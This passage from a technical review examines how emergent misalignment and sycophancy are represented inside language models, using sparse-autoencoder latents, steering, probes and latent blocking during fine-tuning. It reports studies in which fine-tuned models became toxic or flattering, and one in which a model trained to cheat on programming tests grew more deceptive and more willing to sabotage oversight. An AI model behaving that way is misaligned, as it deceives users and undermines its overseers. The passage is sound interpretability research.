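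Latent #10 does not account for all misaligned behavior. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, with little activity in #10. Those models were also fairly incoherent, so this may be a different phenomenon. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. One of the deception tests used questions that the model could answer only with tools it didn't have. Steering with a latent for characters who lie made the model bluff more often on this test, but steering with #10 did not.

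The ten latents also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with the satire latent, #31, caused factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice raised the activation of #31 and #55 and led to more absurd answers, whereas fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice raised the activation of the understatement latent. No fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. Wang and colleagues call the link between particular latents and particular behaviours suggestive, and the comparison of absurd answers used only one training run per dataset.

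Latents can have different effects without representing separate values. In the grid of three values and ten contexts, steering with "honesty in medicine" and with "honesty in law" pushes the model equally far towards honesty, but the first also pushes it towards medicine and the second towards law. The toxic and satire latents might likewise share a willingness to harm the user, with the first adding villainy and the second mockery. To test this, one could remove from each of the ten latents whatever it shares with the other nine and steer with the remainder. If the remainders still caused misalignment, the latents would each have a separate way of causing it. All ten raise the overall misalignment score, but this is not evidence of a shared part, because Wang and colleagues selected them for that effect.

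A different ranking brings out a different shared latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, scored latents by their estimated effect on a particular answer. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer with respect to the activation $\mathbf{x}$, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the score is

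$$-(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

A latent scores highly if the activation lies further than usual along its direction and moving the activation further along that direction makes the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed the difference in each latent's score between good and bad answers to the same prompt, both for a model with emergent misalignment and for another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

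The same latent came first in both cases and was the strongest for steering towards both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. This supports a shared representation, which is surprising because malice and flattery seem very different. But the latent fires most on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme rhetoric, so the two behaviours may share an over-the-top manner rather than a value.

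Which latents belong to a family therefore depends on the measure used to select them. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the models than the top 100 by change in activation did. Templeton and colleagues saw a similar gap in Claude 3 Sonnet. On a prompt that required the model to work out which state Kobe Bryant played basketball in, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that had the largest effect when switched off.

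### The latents that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupre la Tour used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. He added each one back to the misaligned models to see which ones restored good behavior.

Of the ten best re-aligning latents, two fire on answers in question-and-answer text, and four fire on directive, planning, lifestyle and supportive peer advice. Others fire on sad news, official announcements and formal documents. The strongest is #-1, the latent whose activation fell the most. On its own, it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other re-aligning latents made the answers less coherent.

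OpenAI calls latent #-1 the "assistant persona" latent. In web text, it fires on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other latent. It also fires weakly on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message.

The added vector was 40% as long as a typical activation, which is probably far more than fine-tuning had removed. So the result shows that restoring this direction is enough to suppress the misbehaviour, but not that losing it was the main cause.

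Adding the toxic and sarcastic latents could make the original model misaligned, and subtracting them could improve the misaligned models. But many of the best re-aligning latents had little effect on the original model's alignment when subtracted from it. Subtracting latent #-1 made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

Subtracting the assistant latent made the model whimsical rather than malicious, which counts against one simple form of the unification claim, that the toxic and assistant latents are opposite ends of a single axis from malicious to helpful. Because latents are never negative, such an axis would need two of them, with opposite decoder directions. One would rise after fine-tuning and the other would fall, as these two did. But subtracting the assistant latent would also be the same as adding the toxic one, so it would have made the model malicious.

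The asymmetry is easier to explain if the assistant latent, #-1, is a parent and the four advice latents are its children, each carrying some of the parent's direction along with something specific to its kind of advice. Adding a child would then improve the model's behaviour, but the specific part would also make the answers less coherent, which would explain why only #-1 worked without that side effect. To test this, one could remove the direction of #-1 from each advice latent and see whether what is left still re-aligns the model.

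Even if that hierarchy is real, the parent may not be a value. If #-1 represented concern for the user, and nothing else kept the model from doing harm, subtracting it should have led to harm. The whimsical answers suggest that it represents the assistant's role or tone. A model that drops this role could take on many others, few of them harmful. Alternatively, several latents may keep the model from doing harm, so that when one is removed, the others still prevent it. Subtracting the whole group together would help distinguish these explanations.

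### Replications in open-weight models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with SAEs of 131,072 latents. They computed the average change in activation after fine-tuning on bad medical advice and looked for latents whose decoder directions were similar to that change. In Llama, they found one that fires on jailbreaks asking the model to act evil. In Qwen, they found one for fictional villains and two for sarcasm.

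They highlighted ten latents in each model. None had a cosine similarity above 0.14 with the average change, so each accounts for at most 2% of the change's squared length. Yet switching off the ten latents significantly reduced misalignment in both models, though it didn't eliminate it. The persona latents therefore affect the behaviour much more than their share of the change suggests. Oddly, the activation of many of them also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though by less.

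Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four models by adding Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the field itself. Jailbreak, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play latents rose in every model, while latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

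From the latents that changed most, they picked 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant and steered with them, and 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" latent in Gemma 3, which led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random latents that had changed just as much had almost no effect. Steering with a single latent could also reduce misalignment. In Llama fine-tuned on bad medical advice, adding a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 23% to under 2%.

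The case for one shared cause is weaker in these models than the headline figures suggest. The three strongest latents in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt: fantasies of world domination, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Subtracting the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to cure it across all the fields. If all misalignment passed through one direction, a latent that captured it should have caused misalignment when added and cured it when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches whatever is causing the misalignment in that model.

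They also searched a million web documents for those that most activated each harmful latent. Villain and domination latents mostly fired on a few topics. Sarcasm latents fired on documents about very different subjects that shared a mocking tone, and for some latents no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents. So at least some general latents had not split by subject at these dictionary sizes. The search could not show whether they also had gaps, because it looked only at documents on which they fired.

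Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four harmful latents in Llama and one in Qwen. Vetter and colleagues used the same SAEs for those two models, so the overlap shows that two search methods agree, but a newly trained SAE might divide the same directions differently.

### Blocking twenty latents during training

Steering shows what a latent can do when researchers change its activation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (*BLOCK-EM*, 2026) instead prevented the latents from changing and tested whether misalignment still emerged. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and an SAE of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of 32. They compared the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, then used steering to choose 20 latents that could both cause and repair misalignment.

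They then trained the original model on bad advice again, with an added penalty. If $z_k$ is the activation of latent $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ its activation in the original model on the same token, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right]$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. $K^+$ contains the latents that rose in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that fell. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction, so the model can still learn to give bad financial advice by other means.

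Blocking the 20 latents reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models followed their narrow training about 4% less well. Blocking 20 random latents made no difference. The 20 latents came from the finance model alone but worked in every field, and latents found with bad health advice worked for finance. This is good evidence that bad advice in different fields spreads through much the same part of layer 20.

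However, no single latent was responsible. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. To check whether the three latents added between 10 and 13 were special, they blocked only those three, and the effect was weak. The shared part therefore seems to be a group of latents, which is better evidence for one shared subspace than for one shared latent.

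The models also gradually became misaligned again when training continued for more passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. In one case, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty's value stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked latents had not reactivated.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the later layers had learned to bypass the block. They froze every layer after the 20th, and misalignment still returned. They then took a model in which it had returned and, for each new token, replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero although the later layers were unchanged, so the cause had to be present by layer 20. A second search at that layer found 20 latents that could still steer the model, with about 60% of the original set's effect. Blocking a larger set of 100 latents, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment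 lower but did not rule out its return.

The model may have several separate routes to bad behaviour and have switched to another when training blocked the first, which would favour shards. But the penalty applies only to the activations of particular latents, and other latents may carry the same direction, as in absorption. In that case, the model would have kept a single route, and only the latents used to describe it would have changed.

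One could test this by measuring how far the relapsed model's activations had moved along the decoder directions of the 20 blocked latents. A large movement would mean the block had missed the shared direction. If the movement were small, a separate route would be more likely. The experiment that swapped in the original activations can't distinguish between these explanations because it replaced the whole activation at once.

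### Did anyone vary the dictionary size?

The studies of emergent misalignment varied the fine-tuning data, the ranking method and the number of blocked latents. None compared dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of the same model.

| Study | Model | Latents in the SAE | Sizes compared on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.1 million | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | the same SAE | no |
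| Arditi and Chen | Llama, Qwen | 131,000 | no |
| Vetter and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | 131,000 or 262,000 | no |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | mainly Llama | about 131,000 | no |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | yes, but not for personas or values |

The families of sarcasm and advice latents are therefore consistent with splitting but do not demonstrate it. GPT-4o may have one feature for sarcasm that a dictionary of 131,000 latents would represent with one latent. Or it may have separate features for sarcastic advice and sarcastic fiction, in which case a smaller dictionary would merge them or leave some out.

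Comparing these studies doesn't show how dictionary size affects the number of latents about a trait, because differences between models, and in which latents the researchers chose to list, are evidently large enough to hide any effect of size. The GPT-4o dictionary is sixteen times as large as the one for Qwen, and it has four latents directly about sarcasm where Arditi and Chen list two. But their list for Llama has none, although that dictionary is the same size as Qwen's. Arditi and Chen also trained several SAEs on different kinds of text, and the one trained without chat data yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment. The GPT-4o SAE was also trained without chat data.

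*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of latents for the assistant and its personas, had no measurement of splitting for the SAE it used, so it assumed from results on other SAEs that each feature is spread over about 2.5 latents. Under that assumption, a latent that carries part of a feature would fire on $1/2.5 = 40\%$ of the relevant samples, and the paper used this as a cutoff for some of its tokens. The assumption is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but if a persona had split into ten latents, all of them could fall below the cutoff.

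Claude 3 Sonnet is the only production model here with dictionaries of several sizes, and some of its published latents represent something close to a value. Templeton and colleagues name three related to sycophancy. The one for sycophantic praise comes from the dictionary of 1 million latents, and those for "yeah, me too" empathy and sarcastic praise come from the dictionary of 34 million. According to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, fixing the sycophantic praise latent at five times its normal level exaggerated the behaviour.

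Nobody has shown that the broad latent in the small dictionary split into the two narrower ones in the large dictionary, though the pattern looks like a split. Templeton and colleagues give the three as examples of a wider variety, and the larger dictionary may well have its own latent for sincere flattery. Saying "me too" also isn't a kind of praise, so a latent for it would be an odd result of splitting a praise latent. The larger dictionary can also contain general latents alongside specific ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", its five most active latents include one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks in general.

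Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so Anthropic could compare the three decoder directions directly. It could also check whether the larger dictionary's two latents fire on text that activates the smaller dictionary's praise latent, and use stitching to test whether they add information the smaller dictionary lacks.

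## Evidence that needs no dictionary: supervised directions and behaviour

A researcher who computes a direction from labelled examples doesn't choose a dictionary size, so splitting and absorption can't affect the result. But the same model can seem to have one direction for honesty or several, depending on which examples the researcher compares.

### How the labelled examples shape the direction

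Suppose there are ten contexts, and an honest answer in context $j$ has the activation $\mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{c}_j$ while a dishonest one has $\mathbf{c}_j$. If the model represents honesty once, $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the same vector in every context. If it has ten separate kinds of honesty, the ten vectors $\mathbf{h}_j$ are perpendicular to one another. In both cases, every $\mathbf{h}_j$ and $\mathbf{c}_j$ has length 1, and the honesty vectors are perpendicular to the context vectors.

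A researcher who pools all ten contexts and takes a difference of means gets

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j}\mathbf{h}_j$$

The pooled direction is a single direction whether the model has one general honesty or ten separate kinds. If there are ten, it has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each of them, and honest answers in every context still lie further along it than dishonest ones. It would therefore work as a detector in every context even though the model has no general honesty, so this success is weak evidence for the unification claim.

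Testing a direction from medical answers on legal ones is more informative, because it fails if the two kinds of honesty are perpendicular.

But a narrow comparison can also make one value look like several. If the researcher compares honest medical answers with all other answers instead of only dishonest medical ones, the direction will partly represent medicine. The medical and legal directions computed this way have a cosine similarity of only 0.13, even when honesty is the same vector everywhere.

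In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for truth on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but were little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specific truth directions.

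The transfer between the five kinds is good evidence that they share something. The success of the pooled probe is weaker evidence, because a blend of separate directions would also succeed. Steering a smaller Llama model gave some support for a blend, since most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it. But the test used factual questions, which suited the specific directions better.

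The same experiments are a warning about cosine similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations in the test data, explained 98%:

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

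Two probes may differ mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. This lowers their ordinary similarity but makes almost no difference to what they detect.

The layer matters as well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost every answer wrong, but those from the middle layers worked well.

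### Separating agreement from praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether sycophancy is a single behaviour inside a model. They compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral question correctly. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it gives the user an exaggerated compliment, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the claim is true.

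The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present. For each behaviour, they computed a direction at every layer as a difference of means. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

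The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 doesn't require two kinds of agreement. Suppose the model has one direction $\mathbf{a}$ for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{t}$ for the user's claim being true. If all four combinations are equally common, and the researcher compares each behaviour with all the other cases, sycophantic agreement gets the direction $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{t}$ and genuine agreement gets $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{t}$. Their cosine similarity is

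$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2-\|\mathbf{t}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2+\|\mathbf{t}\|^2}$$

This is 1 in layers where the model has not yet computed whether the claim is true, and 0 where the two directions are equally strong. A model with a single representation of agreement, and a representation of truth that appears in the middle layers, would therefore produce similar numbers.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the model with each direction and measured how often each behaviour occurred. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged across layers.

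| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
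| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement can change separately. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement can, because the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. Strengthening a general tendency to agree could therefore only increase sycophantic agreement, and weakening it could only reduce genuine agreement. The researchers steered to increase sycophantic agreement and to reduce genuine agreement, so one shared tendency could have produced the same selective effects.

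Harder tests avoid some of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, so steering could raise or lower that rate. Steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For the genuine agreement direction, the corresponding ratio was 2.9. In conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But both directions made the model change its position slightly more often, by similar amounts (0.14 extra changes per conversation for the sycophantic direction and 0.10 for the genuine one).

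If Claude 3 Sonnet resembles these models, its latents for sycophantic praise and for "yeah, me too" empathy are probably not two pieces of one split feature.

Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues' explanation is that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so steering with it can change them all together even if they are separate. This is similar to the explanation given above for the pooled honesty direction.

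### Dividing sycophantic agreement again

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) splits sycophantic agreement into two further kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user objects with a short phrase such as "No, that's false." In opinion sycophancy, it first takes a neutral position, then adopts the user's opinion.

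They trained probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that didn't. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on the other kind | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
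| Gemma-3-12B | opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Steering gave similar results. In Gemma, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind as on its own. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 11 percentage points, half as much as the factual vector did. The factual vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma's representation is more unified and Llama's more divided.

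However, the conclusion depends on the method. The probe trained on both kinds scored 0.92 on each in Llama, so pooling the examples from the start would have given one direction for sycophancy there too. A probe trained to tell factual from opinion sycophancy was perfect in both models, which could suggest that Gemma's representation is also divided. But that probe may have detected only the type of conversation, because a similar one could tell factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly when the model did *not* give in.

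Sycophancy may also look unified in Gemma partly because its sycophantic replies share wording. A classifier that saw only the text of Gemma's replies, not its activations, scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as well as the probes. One of Gemma's sycophantic replies begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and a probe that detected phrases like this would transfer well between facts and opinions. The text classifier did less well on Llama (0.88 and 0.84). Factual sycophancy in Llama was hard to steer even with its own vector, which Baez and colleagues think may reflect quirks of the dataset. Poor transfer in Llama may therefore have more than one cause.

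They also reduced sycophancy in Llama more by adjusting the two vectors separately than by using one combined vector. The lowest rates they reached without spoiling the replies were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy with separate vectors, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector. The improvement is useful in practice, but we would expect some even if the division were fairly arbitrary, because two adjustable strengths give more freedom than one.

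Two behaviours can also look like one when researchers compare the model components involved, but separate when they compare directions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared factual with opinion agreement in five models. The two relied on many of the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.14 in magnitude.

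### A misalignment direction that transfers between models

The studies of sycophancy started with one label and looked for divisions within it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared models fine-tuned from the same base model on different data and asked whether they had become misaligned in the same way. Nadaf (2026), reviewing the results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the models' difference-of-means directions for misalignment had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

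Removing one such direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers in one model from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. This supports the unification claim better than a pooled direction would, because the direction was computed without using those models. Soligo and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

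The transfer has limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Olmo-3.1-32B. But the medical direction had a similarity of −0.04 with the one from insecure code. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

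Some of the difference comes from the form of the data. When Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code, keeping the content the same, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original in Qwen2.5-32B. A difference of means therefore evidently includes more than the misalignment.

A similarity near zero is therefore compatible with a small shared cause. If two directions each have a similarity of 0.14 (the upper limit for Arditi and Chen's persona latents) with the same latent and share nothing else, their similarity with each other is only 0.02. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent's activation rose after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice. So the medical and code models could share a persona even though their overall directions are almost perpendicular. A shared persona wouldn't explain why removing the code direction made the medical model behave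 worse. Perhaps that direction also includes something that restrains bad behaviour.

Nadaf used a different contrast, in which code did resemble the other domains. Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning, read each reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, where identical subspaces would give 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The design makes overlap more likely because it contrasts the same two kinds of speaker in every domain. Subspaces for writing style, built in a similar way, overlapped even more (0.80).

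Removing this persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. That suggests a shared cause with several dimensions. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed misalignment specifically or the model's general ability to represent characters.

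### How one direction and ten latents can both be right

Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment with one direction, while Wang and colleagues describe it with ten latents in GPT-4o. These descriptions are compatible. If fine-tuning changes the average activation of latent $i$ by $\Delta f_i$, and that latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{d}_i$, the average activation of the whole layer changes by approximately

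$$\Delta\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i \Delta f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A difference of means always gives one direction, even when ten unrelated latents contribute to it, because their contributions sum to a single vector.

It can also reveal a common part that is hard to see in the individual latents. Suppose ten latents rise equally, and each decoder direction is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a specific part of length 3. The specific parts are perpendicular to the common part and to one another. Any two decoder directions then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, and the common part makes up 10% of each direction's squared length. In the sum of the ten directions, the common parts add up to a length of 10 and the specific parts to only about 9.5, so the common part makes up 53% of the squared length.

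If another dataset raised ten different latents with the same common part, the two overall directions would have a similarity of 0.53. Soligo and colleagues found similarities above 0.8, which suggests either that their datasets raised much the same latents in similar proportions, or that the common part is larger than in this example.

Steering with the sum changes all ten latents together, so it can't show whether their individual effects differ. Wang and colleagues found that steering with them one at a time caused different kinds of misbehaviour. One direction may therefore be enough to explain why misalignment spreads from one field of advice to another, while several latents are needed to explain the form it takes.

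### Preferences that change with the task

Behavioural tests need neither a dictionary nor access to activations. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when its task changes. They asked five models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no particular task. The models, which included Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in total.

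Some of the questions compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of tasks, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers only reworded the question and 5% when they changed the randomness of the model's sampling.

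The other questions repeated the experiment in *Utility Engineering* on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money or avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life, varied more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that gap must be noise, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were the same in every setting.

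Trhlik and colleagues interpret the results as a family of context-dependent stances rather than one fixed system of preferences. The same choices could also come from one set of values that the model expresses differently in each task. Suppose the model gives option $A$ a fixed value $u(A)$ and adds $b_j(A)$ for how well the option suits task $j$. A model with a separate value for each task, $u_j(A) = u(A) + b_j(A)$, would make the same choices, so more choice data could never distinguish the two.

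The extra term might have nothing to do with values, since a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its prediction of what the user expects.

Emergent misalignment raises the same problem. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled their training data, as measured by the original model's activations. Harmfulness and distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Many local habits that each affect nearby prompts would produce this result, but so would a single persona that becomes more active on familiar prompts. Li and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a general evil persona.

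Interventions can help separate these explanations. For instance, a researcher could steer with a direction computed only from news articles and check whether the model's Reddit posts change in the same way.

### Where to stop dividing

Supervised directions are good for testing whether two behaviours can change separately. They don't show how many behaviours there are, because the researcher has to name the candidates first. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by motive into agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They used system prompts to give Gemma-2-9B a personality for each motive. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe could distinguish the three personalities perfectly, although their strongest directions were nearly parallel.

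Perfect separation is not surprising, because different system prompts should leave some trace in the activations. Separation still reached 96.7% in a version without personality prompts, where only the situation suggested the motive. Jain and colleagues describe their three motives as a hypothesis, not a complete list, and they have not yet tested whether steering can turn one motive into another.

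Requiring that the parts can move separately rules out some divisions, but this test also needs a threshold. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted steering at a layer as selective if the intended behaviour changed by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. Between 11% and 63% of layers passed, depending on the model and the behaviour. With a stricter threshold, fewer behaviours would count as separate.

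Two parts that clearly move separately may each contain further parts. Honest medical advice might divide into advice about drugs and advice about surgery, which a researcher with enough labelled examples could also test. If those two moved separately, advice about drugs might divide again into advice about antibiotics and advice about painkillers.

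## Whether "one shared representation" is relative to dictionary size

A researcher may never reach a natural stopping point when dividing honest advice into narrower kinds, and the same may be true of an SAE as its dictionary grows. The model might still have a definite set of features that these methods fail to find. If it has no such set, the number of honesty features depends on the level of detail chosen. Researchers disagree about whether such a set exists, and the answer affects what it can mean to say that a model represents a value once.

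### One set of features at different resolutions

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE with no limit on dictionary size would find. Many of these features form clusters with similar directions. A dictionary too small to separate the members of a cluster has one latent that covers roughly the same inputs less precisely. On this view, the three latents for honest advice are closer to the model's own features, and the single latent in the small dictionary summarises them.

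They suspect that the features in a cluster have similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, features that fire on full stops in different kinds of text would all predict a space and a capital letter. Features for medical and legal honesty could likewise have similar directions just because both lead to phrases such as "it depends", even if the model computes what is honest separately in each field.

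If the conjecture is right, dictionary size matters less, because a small dictionary is still correct at a coarser level. Some support comes from an experiment by Bricken and colleagues on two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained a dictionary on each model and matched every latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons.

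But composition predicts much the same results. Latents that combine a few general features also form clusters, because they share parts, and SAEs trained on similar text should find many of the same combinations. An unlimited dictionary wouldn't identify the true features either, since Dorrell showed that such a dictionary can be optimal with one latent for every data point. A supporter could define the true features as the ones that a large but finite dictionary finds, but would then need a reason to choose a particular size. Bricken and colleagues concede that on some theories, finding the correct number of features "may not be well-posed".

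### Is "the" in physics a real feature?

One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A local code has a separate unit for "the" in physics, while a compositional code combines a unit for "the" with a unit for physics. The researchers expected a compositional code and asked why they had found a local one.

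The sparsity penalty may cause this, as in the invented grid of values and contexts. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term to counter the penalty's effect. The term compares many inputs at once instead of measuring sparsity on each input alone.

Bricken and colleagues nevertheless think that the model itself uses a local code to some extent, because a local code allows sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, each direction adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible next token. Suppose the direction for "the" adds 2 to the score of every noun, and the direction for physics adds 3 to the score of "Lagrangian". Then "Lagrangian" scores 5 after "the" in a physics text, even if 7 would predict the text better. Raising either amount would bring the score to 7 but make predictions worse in other contexts. A direction specific to "the" in physics can raise the score to 7 without affecting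 those contexts.

This suggests a test. Let $s$ be the amount that the layer adds to a token's score in each of four situations, and compute

$$s(\text{the, physics}) - s(\text{the, other}) - s(\text{a, physics}) + s(\text{a, other})$$

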